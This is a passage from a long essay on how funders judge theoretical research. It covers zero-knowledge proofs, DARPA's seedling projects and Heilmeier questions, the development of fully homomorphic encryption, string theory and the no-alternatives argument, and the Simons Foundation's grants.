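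A lying prover can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so the verifier catches her half the time. After 20 rounds, her chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million. An honest prover reveals nothing beyond the truth of her claim, because each answer by itself looks like a random number. The verifier could have made up an equally convincing record by choosing the coin tosses first and then inventing numbers to fit them. A proof came to be defined as zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything he saw without the prover's help, because he then learns only that the claim is true.

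Conferences rejected the paper four times between 1983 and 1985 before one accepted the fifth version. The first version was titled "Proofs with Untrusted Oracles" and the second "Interactive and Minimal Computations." Micali recalled in Crépeau (1996), *Guest Editor's Introduction*, that all conferences "systematically rejected" zero-knowledge proofs. He joked that the most successful approach in those years was to publish nothing on the subject. A conference accepted a related paper in 1984, but its authors argued for so long about how to write it properly that no written version appeared in the proceedings. Micali also joked that the typewritten manuscript revealed a lot about how theory was funded.

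These referees may have been less mistaken than Merkle's. Goldwasser says that the definitions improved from one submission to the next and that the protocol changed a little, so the referees didn't reject the same paper four times. The first abstract already contained the main idea, that one person should convince another while releasing no more information than necessary, but it mixed this with claims about the relative difficulty of computing various functions. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), defines zero-knowledge proofs in one sentence of its abstract. But some people also resisted the idea itself. Goldwasser recalls them objecting that a proof is something written down in a book, not a conversation with coin tosses.

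Within about a year of the paper's acceptance, Micali, Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson had shown that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, every statement with a short, easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Goldreich and Wigderson had not co-written the original paper, so other researchers were already building on the idea long before it had practical applications. A funder who waited for those applications before supporting the original authors would have missed the years when they most needed support.

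### The rejections nobody counted

Stories like Merkle's can't establish that experts reject important ideas because they are new, though researchers have since tried to measure such a bias. Merkle published his rejection letters because he turned out to be right, and people whose papers deserved rejection seldom publish theirs. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers *Communications of the ACM* or the theory conferences rejected in those years, or how many of those were good. An unknown student who cites no literature and claims to do what experts consider impossible is probably wrong most of the time.

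In Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), *Interview with Martin Hellman*, the interviewer suggested that stories about successful "crazy" ideas suffer from selection bias. Hellman disagreed, saying he had asked winners of a leading communications prize how people first viewed their work, and at least half said it had been considered crazy. But he cited only prizewinners, and failed ideas may be called crazy more often. If people call 50% of great ideas and 90% of failed ideas crazy, the likelihood ratio is about 0.56, so the reaction counts against an idea.

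The open researchers' work included a failure. One of the two papers that Hellman read out in October 1977 described a public-key system that he and Merkle had based on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items that add up to a given total. Shamir later broke the system, even though capable researchers had built it on a precise mathematical problem and the threat of prosecution suggested that it mattered.

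Merkle had no track record and almost no support from experts, but he had stated his problem precisely and had a partial solution. Fabry and Hellman recognized its value, and neither was part of the secret world of professional cryptography. Graham showed that an outsider could find the method's main weakness with simple arithmetic, and she could have confirmed its main claim the same way. A funder could have paid a mathematician to do both in a day. This would have distinguished Merkle from most people who claim to have done the impossible, but it would not have shown that anyone would want the result. GCHQ's managers had a much better method and knew it worked, but they had no use for it.

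## DARPA's seedling projects and the Heilmeier questions, 1975 to 2026

DARPA, the US defense research agency, routinely funds seedlings, which are small, short projects that test cheaply whether an idea merits a full program. Merkle's puzzles never got such a test. DARPA also asks a list of blunt questions about every proposed program. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote the list, and theorists find some of his questions very hard to answer.

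### Program managers

DARPA does little research itself. Its program managers pitch projects to the agency's leaders and, once they have approval, invite universities and companies to propose work. Federal Times reported in 2017 that managers in the Defense Sciences Office, which covers mathematics, generally stay three to five years. If a theory takes 20 years to become useful, as Project Hindsight found that undirected research could, four to seven successive managers would have to support it.

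Outside reviewers have little say in this system, and in the 1960s they had almost none. The agency supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or specific deliverables, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, gave MIT a great deal of agency money and later went back to teach there. One MIT project on shared computers spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on artificial intelligence, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The same office started the work that led to the internet, though its way of awarding money looks far too cozy now. Nobody was then collecting the data needed to compare such managers' choices with those of review panels.

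### The questions

DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions. Merkle never applied to DARPA, but his 1974 student proposal shows how well a theorist might answer them.

| Question | What Merkle could have answered |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Let two people agree on a secret while an enemy hears everything they send |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They deliver keys in advance by a safe route, which is slow and costly |
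| What is new, and why should it succeed? | The puzzles, with arithmetic that anyone can check |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Only a guess, since hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography |
| What are the risks? | An enemy with a great many machines |
| What will it cost? | A student's salary |
| How long will it take? | No honest answer |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Midterm: a method that costs the enemy far more work than the users. Final: one that would stop a government |

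Merkle does fairly well because he already had a partial solution. Most researchers proposing theory-first programs apply before they have one, so they can't say how long the work will take or describe an exam that a non-expert could mark, and they can only speculate about what difference success would make. Heilmeier's own wording of that last question was harsher. He asked what difference a project would make to national security, even if it succeeded beyond its backers' wildest dreams.

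Heilmeier's question about which "exams" will show whether a project has succeeded can still be worth asking a theorist. If a funder had pressed Rashevsky for a final exam in 1934, the funder would have learned early that he had none to offer.

DARPA doesn't always use the same version of the list. The one Federal Times printed has seven questions. It omits those about exams and risks and adds one about whether the military or somebody else could take over the work. Bill Regli, then acting director of the Defense Sciences Office, told researchers to bring him problems they did not know how to solve. He said they commonly arrive with a technique they want to work on and haven't thought about what problem it would solve. That is a fair warning to theorists, and having to name a problem is much less demanding than having to provide a schedule.

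### What Heilmeier wanted from artificial intelligence

Heilmeier had developed liquid crystal displays at RCA, an electronics company. In DARPA's interview *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), he recalled that some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders that released money, but he read every one. When he asked artificial intelligence researchers about progress, he found that they wrote no useful reports and expected money without proposals. They told him that their job was to do basic research and his was to get them the money.

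He also had to defend his budget in Congress, where some members wanted to move money from research to weapons systems. He wanted to know what the technology could do now, "not 20 years from now."

On April 2, 1975, Licklider, who was back in charge of the computing office, sent the leading researchers a long, worried email titled *Retransmission of 'Easter Message' Earlier Sent to 'Ernest'* (Licklider, 1975). The agency had spent more than $50 million on basic research in artificial intelligence over more than ten years, and any director would ask what national defense had got for it. Most people who heard that question, he wrote, answered "I don't know" or even "nothing." Military officials wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were. His office could point to a way of organizing a computer's memory, a big part of time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once), and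 programs that matched human experts in narrow fields.

Licklider complained that Heilmeier, the new director, judged programs by asking who in the Defense Department needed the results and would pay for them immediately. Licklider thought that the big military gains would come from entirely new methods, which have no buyer while they are being developed. Heilmeier's own list of tasks included reading Morse code through noise, picking key words out of speech and helping with sonar.

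The office's budget for artificial intelligence would not fall, but it now had to pay for applications too, so basic research would get less. Heilmeier wanted the National Science Foundation or another agency to fund more of the basic research. Licklider disliked the change but conceded part of the case for it. He wrote that basic science "cannot really get along playing so much to itself," as his field probably did.

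In August 1975, John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, learned by email that headquarters would not spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems" (SAILDART, 1975). That judgment now looks mistaken. Robin Milner had built an early proof-checking program in McCarthy's laboratory in 1972, and Intel later used one of its descendants to verify the arithmetic in its chips. But a defense official in 1975 could hardly have foreseen that use, which came more than 20 years later.

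### How much harm it did

As Heilmeier remembered it, university scientists worked on a few near-term problems, such as recognizing a Morse operator by the rhythm of his tapping, and in return DARPA continued to fund their basic research. He thought they did reasonably well on Morse code and sonar.

McCarthy didn't describe a disaster either, but he remembered the pressure differently. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), he dated it to about 1970, just after the Mansfield Amendment became law, when officials began to ask, "What are you going to do for us now?" Nilsson (2013), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, writes that DARPA's managers softened the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s by describing computer research in terms of its applications. If so, Heilmeier may have done more to end this pretense than to change what the law required.

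McCarthy also said that the agency's doctrines changed much more than the work it paid for. His own laboratory continued its robotics work after officials claimed to have abolished the subject. The group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey, suffered far more. McCarthy's Formal Reasoning Group, the part of his laboratory that headquarters had wanted to cut, still got nearly all its money from DARPA in 1989.

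The field as a whole grew, with membership of the main American society for artificial intelligence rising from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Nilsson (2013), in *Boomtimes*, concludes that the promise of applications sustained overall funding while basic research had difficulties. We can't tell from the membership figures whether theory suffered, because the new members may all have been working on applications, and nobody has a record of the theoretical work that researchers gave up.

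Heilmeier had concentrated on six large projects, including the first stealth aircraft. His one regret was that he could perhaps have spent more time on computer science, where people still had to make basic inventions and progress took longer.

Heilmeier's approach worked well when a scientific discovery could be tested with equipment that already existed. A few university scientists who advised the Pentagon realized that sound stays more orderly as it crosses the ocean than anyone had thought. The Navy already had underwater microphones off both coasts, so DARPA could test the idea by comparing the signals from two sets of them, and show that this located quiet submarines at long range.

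### From seedling to program

Anyone may propose a seedling, ideally after talking to a program manager. In a March 2017 guide, DARPA recommended starting with a two-page summary, which managers in the relevant office read and comment on. A longer abstract and a full proposal can follow. A seedling typically lasts three to nine months and employs very few people to answer one specific question. DARPA wants to find out whether "disbelief" in an idea can turn into "mere doubt," which it considers a good state of mind for starting a program.

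If a seedling project's results are encouraging and the agency's leaders agree, DARPA announces a program and invites proposals. Otherwise the funding ends, even if the researchers did everything they promised. A finding that the idea won't work is still useful to the agency, though less welcome to the researchers.

DARPA's biology office ran an unusually fast call for seedling projects, described in *Seedling Week* (2024). It posted the call on January 31, 2024 and gave applicants two weeks to write an abstract. Those it invited back sent up to 20 slides and a budget by March 18. In the week of March 25, they had 30 minutes to present and 15 to answer questions. DARPA planned to tell them the result the same day and sign contracts that afternoon. It expected to make up to six awards of at most $500,000 each.

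Reviewers judged proposals on scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and realistic costs, in that order of importance. They assessed each proposal on its own and didn't rank it against the others. DARPA warned applicants not to cut costs by offering safe ideas or staffing the work with junior people.

In September 2025 the Defense Sciences Office renewed a similar scheme, *Disruptioneering* (DARPA, 2025). Each call stays open for at most 60 days and describes a project of one or two phases, and DARPA can make the second phase depend on the results of the first. The office's general call, *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (DARPA, 2025), accepted proposals on any new subject until June 2026 and offered a fast route for smaller proposals.

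| | Seedling Week | Disruptioneering | General call, fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most money per award | $500,000 | Varies by call | $2 million |
| Time to an award | Same day as the presentation | Under 120 days from the posting of the call | Within 30 days of selection |
| What DARPA wants | New ideas in biology that could lead to programs | A prototype, and a view on whether the area deserves more money | Revolutionary research on any subject the office isn't already funding |

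DARPA seems never to have published the share of seedlings that become programs. IARPA, which does similar work for the US intelligence agencies, also hasn't given that share in *Seedling Information*, but it does list past projects there. In 12 months, one project improved a holographic display's brightness, speed and energy efficiency tenfold, and it supplied many of the measures for a later program. Another, on working out where a video was filmed, supported a program called Finder. A list like this can't show what share of seedlings become programs unless it also records what happened to every other project.

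An example with invented numbers shows why a cheap test can be so valuable. Suppose a funder has 200 ideas, ten of which would succeed, and a full program costs $50 million. Funding them all costs $10 billion, or $1 billion per success. Now suppose the funder first tests each idea with a $500,000 seedling, and eight of the ten good ideas and 19 of the 190 bad ones pass. The funder pays for 200 seedlings and 27 programs, about $1.45 billion in all, and gets eight successes at about $180 million each. Almost all of the saving comes from rejecting bad ideas before they become full programs.

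### Fully homomorphic encryption

In cryptography, for example, DARPA picked up a theory once somebody had proved it and then helped to make it practical. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This would let a hospital send encrypted records to another company's computers for analysis and decrypt only the answer.

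RSA can do part of this. With Cocks's version and the public number 35, the message 2 encrypts to 18 and the message 4 encrypts to 9. Multiplying 18 by 9 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 22, which decrypts to 8, the product of the two messages. But addition doesn't work, because 18 + 9 is 27, which decrypts to 13 instead of 6. A general computation needs both operations, and for 31 years nobody knew whether any secure scheme could provide them.

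In 2009 Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, found a fully homomorphic encryption scheme, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. His original version uses advanced algebra, but the next year he and three colleagues published a simpler one that shows the idea. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the sender adds a small even number to it as noise and then adds a multiple of 101. So 1 might become 7 × 101 + 6 + 1, which is 714, or 4 × 101 + 4 + 1, which is 409. The receiver divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (a 1) or even (a 0).

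Multiplying 714 by 409 gives 292,026, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by the key. Because 35 is odd, the answer is correctly 1, but the noise has grown from 7 and 5 to 35. Multiplying by 409 again raises the noise to 175, which is larger than the key. The remainder is then 74, which is even, so the receiver reads 0 instead of 1.

Gentry's main insight was a way to reduce the noise. Decryption normally removes it, but whoever does the computing mustn't see the message. So the owner of the data supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the computer uses it to run the decryption procedure on encrypted data. The result is a fresh encryption of the same message with less noise. If the decryption procedure is simple enough to finish before the noise grows too large, the computer can refresh the data as often as needed and perform a computation of any length.

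Gentry's fully homomorphic encryption scheme was a remarkable theoretical result, but it was too slow to be practical. In *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (2011), Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that one refresh took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the security level. At 30 minutes each, a billion refreshes would take about 57,000 years.

DARPA started a program called PROCEED at about that time to make computing on encrypted data practical. Forbes reported in 2011 that it would cost about $20 million. Progress was easy to measure because researchers could compare running times. In 2012 Gentry, Halevi and Nigel Smart needed about 36 hours to run a standard encryption routine on encrypted data, and by 2015 their updated software took about four minutes. Also in 2015, Léo Ducas and Daniele Micciancio used a different scheme and got a single refresh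 down to less than a second. DARPA paid for part of this work, but some of the progress came from elsewhere, including a European group that reached a tenth of a second in 2016.

Encrypted computing in software was still too slow for most uses. In 2021 DARPA chose four teams, led by Duality, Galois, SRI International and Intel, for a second program, DPRIVE, which aimed to build specialized chips that would bring encrypted computing to within about a factor of ten of the speed of ordinary computing. In simulation, one design ran about 5,400 times as fast as software on a normal processor. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated a real chip, and IEEE Spectrum reported that it was between about 1,000 and 5,500 times as fast as one of Intel's server processors on key operations.

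After 2009, the obvious answer to Heilmeier's last question was to time the computation. A program manager who didn't understand the algebra could compare the result with last year's. Before 2009, there was nothing to time. A nine-month seedling on the 1978 problem would almost certainly have failed in any year until then, and DARPA would have learned almost nothing from the failure about whether a solution existed.

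### What a seedling could test in pure theory

DARPA invites theoretical work. In its 2025 call, the Defense Sciences Office lists mathematics as an area of interest, along with "foundations of intelligence," which is fairly close to agent foundations. The office says that its newer contracts pay researchers for carrying out the work, not for meeting aggressive targets, so that risky ideas stand a chance. A theorist could therefore be paid for a serious attempt at a proof even if the attempt fails. But in the same call, the office asks for clearly defined deliverables and a schedule for aggressively pursuing performance metrics. The payment rules thus suit an applicant who can't predict the outcome better than the selection criteria do.

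A theoretical seedling works best when a theorem already exists and one doubt prevents its use. IARPA funded one on a method for training computers on examples that come with extra comments. Theory showed that the comments should speed up learning, and an experiment had matched the accuracy of a standard method with far less training data. But the new method took ten times as much computation, so researchers used the seedling to study whether they could remove the extra computation without losing the benefit.

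A small project could test Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents and causal models in the same way, by counting how many queries it takes to reconstruct a toy agent's causal model. A huge number would suggest that the theorem is hard to use in practice, while a modest one would justify a larger grant.

Other theoretical work has no such doubt to settle, because nobody yet has the right definitions, and staged funding can do harm there. Suppose 80% of the good ideas in the invented example pass the seedling stage, and so do 80% of the bad ones, because any competent theorist can produce a decent paper in nine months. The funder pays for 160 programs, loses two of the ten successes and spends slightly more per success than it would without seedlings. Staged grants, like annual milestones, also tempt researchers to choose easy questions.

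DARPA has still supported some theory of this kind, partly because it didn't examine the work closely. McCarthy said officials occasionally noticed that his group's reports were overdue and asked for them. The group would send some, but he never saw any evidence that anybody read them.

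## String theory, the Simons Foundation and judging theory without experiments, 1984 to 2026

Once Craig Gentry had found a way to compute on encrypted data, DARPA could measure progress by timing the computations. Physicists have no such test for string theory, although hundreds of them have worked on it since 1984. The theory treats electrons, quarks and all other particles as vibrations of tiny strings, and its supporters hope it will describe gravity together with the other forces. According to *The No Alternatives Argument*, by the philosophers Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), the theory's characteristic effects probably lie many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of today's experiments.

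*It from Qubit* (Preskill, 2023), a dinner speech by a Caltech physicist, describes how string theory took off. Theorists first proposed strings as a model of particles such as protons, but a better theory of those particles arrived in 1973, and soon only a handful of people still worked on strings. In August 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that an inconsistency most physicists expected to rule out the theory cancels out in one version of it, and young theorists rushed to work on it. A funder who asked leading physicists about strings in July 1984 and again a year later would probably have heard opposite answers, even though nobody had any new data.

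### Jobs, grants and agreement

Two 2006 books, Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* and Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong*, attacked string theory's dominance. Smolin, a physicist, and Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, complained that the theory had made no testable predictions, yet its supporters had great influence over jobs and grants. If young theorists needed to work on strings to have a career, the size of the field was poor evidence of its merit. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, is much friendlier to string theory, but also notes that a young physicist might choose the most popular theory for the job prospects.

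The charge is hard to prove, because a field that hires only believers looks much like one in which good arguments have won over most able people. Preskill's memories suggest that experts' training affects their opinions. Stephen Hawking had argued that black holes destroy information about whatever falls into them. In 1992 Preskill and a colleague reported an emerging consensus at a workshop that Hawking was essentially right. At a conference the next year, participants voted about 60 to 40 that information survives. About 60% of them called themselves particle physicists and 40% specialists in relativity, and Preskill thinks the match may not be a coincidence. Most people in his field have since come to believe, without an experiment, that the information gets out.

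Defenders of string theory reply that it has produced mathematics and tools used in other fields. For example, string theorists noticed that extra dimensions of two different shapes can give the same physics, so a hard calculation about one shape can become an easier one about the other. In 1991 physicists used this "mirror symmetry" to count certain curves on a shape that geometers were studying. Their answer disagreed with two mathematicians' result, and the mathematicians then found a mistake in their program. Maxim Kontsevich later turned mirror symmetry into a precise conjecture, which Nick Sheridan has proved in several cases, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Investigators*.

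Geometers don't care whether strings exist, so their interest is strong evidence that the mathematics is good but weaker evidence that the physics is right. Dawid doubts anyone has shown that a theory's tendency to generate new mathematics makes it more likely to be true. He points out that a 19th-century mathematician could get a lot of new mathematics out of spaces with very many dimensions precisely because such spaces went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

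### Three reasons to trust an untested theory

Dawid thinks that string theorists can have good reasons for some confidence in their theory before any experiment. He offers three arguments:

- No alternatives: physicists have looked hard and for a long time for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
- Track record: similar theories in the same field have usually turned out right when somebody tested them.
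- Unexpected explanations: the theory also explains things that nobody built it to explain. String theorists often cite the entropy of black holes.

All three arguments depend on the idea that few possible theories could fit the facts. If only one can, a theory that fits them must be the right one. The connection is least obvious in the argument from unexpected explanations. Suppose a field has ten problems and only two possible theories that could solve them. Each theory will have to solve several problems, including some that its inventors weren't thinking about. If there are a hundred possible theories, a theory built for one problem may well solve only that one.

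Dawid concedes that none of these arguments is strong alone. Physicists may have found no alternatives because they weren't clever enough. A good track record means little if the new theory differs from the old ones, and unexpected explanations may come from a deeper link between the problems that has nothing to do with the theory. The arguments are stronger together because a record of successful predictions, for instance, is hard to explain if scientists are simply bad at finding theories. Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously, largely on grounds like these, before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. He thinks string theory needs all three arguments because it's much harder to understand than its predecessors.

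Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory of quantum gravity, objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that alternatives to string theory do exist. He also thinks people who have devoted their lives to a theory pile up arguments like Dawid's to protect it when experimental results go against it. By 2016 the Large Hadron Collider had found none of the new particles many string theorists had hoped for. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) finds the supposed precedents awkward and suggests that Dawid's arguments appeal to string theorists partly because they seem to justify the theory's dominance.

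A funder needs to know only that a theory is worth more work, not that it is probably right, and the critics are milder on that question. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), which criticizes Dawid's criteria, grants that everyone treats unexpected explanations as a sign of promise. Rovelli accepts such arguments for a preliminary appraisal.

### What a failed search for alternatives proves

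Dawid and his two colleagues proved a theorem about the argument from no alternatives. Let T mean that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F that scientists have looked for an alternative and failed to find one. The theorem gives conditions under which F makes T more probable:

- Once someone knows how many alternatives exist, learning that the search failed tells them nothing more about whether the theory is right.
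- The difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on how many alternatives exist.
- Extra alternatives never make a search more likely to fail, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely to fail.
- Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
- The number of alternatives is uncertain, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes both T and F more likely.

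The proof compares the probability that T and F are both true with what it would be if they were unrelated:

P(T and F) − P(T) P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ).

Here yᵢ is the probability that exactly *i* alternatives exist, and dⱼ is the probability that the problem has difficulty *j*. With *i* alternatives, the theory is right with probability tᵢ, and a search at difficulty *j* fails with probability fᵢⱼ. The sum runs over all difficulties and all pairs *i* and *k*. Having fewer alternatives never lowers *t* or *f*, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The last condition makes at least one term positive, so a failed search must raise the theory's probability. With slightly extended conditions, this holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives but isn't certain.

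The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase, which may be tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that no alternatives exist, in which case the theory has a 90% chance of being right. Otherwise there are many alternatives, and the theory has a 10% chance of being right. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are many alternatives, a search for them fails 20% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one. If there are none, it always fails. A failed search then raises the theory's probability from 26% to 35%, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 72%. Dawid and his colleagues themselves say that failure may mainly show that a problem is too difficult for current science.

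| | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Serious search, 20% chance of no alternatives | 26% | 35% |
| Serious search, 60% chance of no alternatives | 58% | 69% |
| Half-hearted search, 20% chance of no alternatives | 26% | 27% |

A good track record in the field could justify the higher starting figure in the middle row, which changes the result much more than the search does. The bottom row assumes that people would miss existing alternatives 95% of the time because hardly anyone is looking. Failure after a serious search is 1.8 times as likely if there are no alternatives as if there are many, but after a half-hearted search it is only 1.05 times as likely. Smolin's and Woit's complaint therefore matters to the calculation. If jobs go mainly to people who work on strings, physicists' failure to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists, and a funder who wants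 the argument to be convincing has to pay some people to look for alternatives.

Philosophers have challenged other parts of the result. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that evidence of this kind can support a theory. One might also expect hard problems to have fewer solutions, contrary to the second condition. Frederik Herzberg proved a more general version without that condition in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014). Tushar Menon argued that the effect is large only for someone who starts with implausible beliefs about how many alternatives exist. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that such beliefs are plausible in a successful research field.

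That reply limits the argument to fields that have already had successes. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger noted the same limit for philosophy, which has no record of empirical tests from which to estimate how much a failed search should count.

### How the Simons Foundation chooses people

Jim Simons could judge theory better than most donors. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at 23 and chaired the mathematics department at Stony Brook University, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Simons Foundation*. In the 1970s he and Shiing-Shen Chern published work in geometry that later became a standard tool in theoretical physics, including string theory. He made his fortune running a hedge fund, and in 1994 he and his wife, Marilyn, set up the Simons Foundation to support basic science.

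The Simons Foundation's Investigator awards paid established theorists to work on whatever they thought best. Under the terms in its *Simons Investigators* (2017), a university could nominate two people in a field, preferably without their knowledge. The nominator wrote up to two pages about the person's achievements, mainly those of the past five years. Nobody had to submit a research plan. A winner got $100,000 a year for research and submitted a brief annual report. Before the end of year five, the foundation reviewed what the Investigator had done and seemed likely to do next, then decided whether to renew the award for a second and final five years. CU Boulder's *Simons Investigators in Mathematics, Physics, Astrophysics and Computer Science* lists $150,000 a year for awards starting in January 2024.

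Unlike Sloan's young fellows, Simons Investigators already had tenure and a long record, so choosing them took less foresight.

The string theorist Hirosi Ooguri was among the first Investigators. Caltech reports that the foundation chose him for new ways of using one kind of string theory to do calculations in another. The foundation evidently valued progress within string theory whether or not the theory describes the real world. It was stricter with physicists who worked on living things, because it required their theories to connect with an experiment eventually, which Rashevsky would have found hard to do.

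The Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) reports that the foundation has since discontinued the Investigator program, although some current Investigators received five more years of funding. The foundation still supports individual mathematicians in smaller ways. In 2025 it funded 50 of 154 applications for awards that extend a one-term sabbatical to a full year.

### Seven years for a team

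The foundation's larger grants go to groups of researchers at several universities, which it calls collaborations. Carleton University's *Simons Foundation* gives the terms for the current round:

| Step | Terms |
|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Due October 29, 2026, with a reply in January 2027 |
| Full proposal | By invitation only, due February 25, 2027 |
| First grant | Up to $2 million a year for four years |
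| Review | Scientific impact, at the end of the four years |
| Extension | Up to three more years |

In an earlier round, the foundation could also invite teams to present their plans in person, according to the University of Guelph's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and Physical Sciences 2020*. Funding ends after year seven, according to a call on Grantable's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences Grant*.

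Applicants must show that "a significant, new development" has opened up their subject, and there should be little doubt that answering their questions would be a major scientific milestone. This excludes most theory at its riskiest stage. String theorists could have met the condition in 1985 but not in 1983, and Shannon could hardly have met it in 1941.

The foundation also asks for goals by which it can measure progress. In the 2020 call these were "initial activities and goals," and the director of a collaboration could change its direction later. This flexibility avoids much of the harm the National Academies expected from annual milestones in basic research. Carleton's summary of the current terms mentions "measurable milestones," which sounds stricter but may only be a paraphrase, since UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025) still has the older wording.

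Three collaborations won support in 2025. One, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford, is looking for the principles behind learning in AI systems. The other two study black holes and the mathematics of quantum fields.

### It from Qubit

The It from Qubit collaboration brought together experts on gravity and on quantum information. They proposed it in March 2015 and presented it to the foundation on April 30. Preskill, who was there, says the proposal followed several years of remarkable progress, provoked largely by an idea about black holes that most of the group think is wrong.

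Much of the progress built on string theory. In 1997 Juan Maldacena had found strong evidence that a theory of gravity in a certain kind of space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the boundary of that space, rather as a flat hologram holds a three-dimensional image. In 2006 Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi proposed a formula that connects the two:

S = A / 4G.

*S* measures the entanglement (quantum correlations stronger than any ordinary objects can have) between one region of the boundary and the rest. *A* is the area of the smallest surface inside the space that shares the region's edge, and *G* is the strength of gravity, in units that set the other constants to 1. So an amount of quantum information on the boundary equals an area in the interior. Ahmed Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow then realized that the boundary stores the interior the way an error-correcting code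 stores data, so part of the boundary can be erased without losing what is deep inside. Preskill says few researchers in 2014 knew both subjects well enough to see this.

The Simons Foundation's *It From Qubit* lists the team's large questions, including whether spacetime emerges from entanglement, whether black holes have interiors and whether quantum computers can simulate all physical phenomena. It also lists seven much narrower starting projects. Horacio Casini led one on the ambiguous definition of entanglement in some theories of forces. By the last annual meeting, in December 2022, he and his collaborators had resolved a central part of that ambiguity, according to the Simons Foundation's *2022 Simons Collaboration on It from Qubit Annual Meeting*. At the same meeting, Dorit Aharonov presented a method for simulating a kind of noisy quantum circuit on ordinary computers. Experimenters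 had been using such circuits to argue that quantum computers are superior, and her result was strong evidence that the argument fails for large circuits.

The large questions stayed open. At the group's final conference, in summer 2023, Preskill said they still had no complete answer about what is inside a black hole, and he wanted to know what space is made of. Much of the work also concerned a kind of space unlike our universe. Two speakers at the 2022 meeting offered very different ways of extending the work to more realistic universes.

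The foundation had nevertheless extended the grant after four years. The meeting report cites "major advances" and a new community that will continue the science, but it seems to have been written by participants, who are hardly neutral. Use of the research by outsiders would be better evidence. The *Snowmass white paper* (2022) describes benefits to quantum information science as well as to gravity, though it too comes from people in the area.

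The Simons Collaboration on the Nonperturbative Bootstrap ended in the same year and came closer to experiment. Its members study quantum fields with strong forces, for which the usual approximations fail. They write down conditions that any consistent theory must satisfy and use computers to rule out theories that violate them. Their stated aim was to map all possible quantum field theories. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) credits better software with spectacular breakthroughs in part of this work. At the seventh and last annual meeting, Yifei He described a calculation of how particles called pions scatter off each other. It needed only a few measured or estimated quantities as input and agreed well with experiments, according to the Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Nonperturbative Bootstrap Annual Meeting*. But the collaboration was far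 from a complete map, and another speaker reviewed the method's progress in the simplest case, with one dimension.

Both collaborations ended when they reached the seven-year limit, so their ending isn't evidence of their quality. The decision after four years is more informative, but only if some teams fail the review. In its public accounts of progress, the foundation mostly describes new results, honors for grantees and lively communities. Its annual report for 2024, for instance, has stories from a Chilean mountaintop, a Kenyan lake and a Scottish laboratory (Simons Foundation, 2025). Preskill's dinner speech is probably the frankest statement about what It from Qubit left undone.

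### A donor who could read the papers

A donor with Simons's training can follow a proof, knows whom to ask about it and has learned from experience that a good problem may take years. Other donors have to choose their advisers by reputation. In a field like string theory, those advisers could easily be string theorists, who have a stake in whether the field gets more money.

But the advantage is smaller than it looks. Warren Weaver had been a mathematics professor before he joined the Rockefeller Foundation, but he still needed other people to tell him what was wrong with Rashevsky's biology. Simons couldn't determine from his knowledge of geometry whether strings exist. The Simons Foundation also relies on experts, and in 2025 its advisory board for these programs consisted of four mathematicians and three theoretical physicists. Simons died in 2024, so the foundation no longer has his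 judgment to draw on.

Simons's training as a mathematician may have mattered more in deciding what he was willing to fund. A mathematician can consider a theorem worth the money even if nobody ever uses it. String theory met that standard long ago, but since 1984 it has not produced an answer for a donor who wants to know what the universe is made of.

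## Statistical evidence on how well funders pick research, 2011 to 2026

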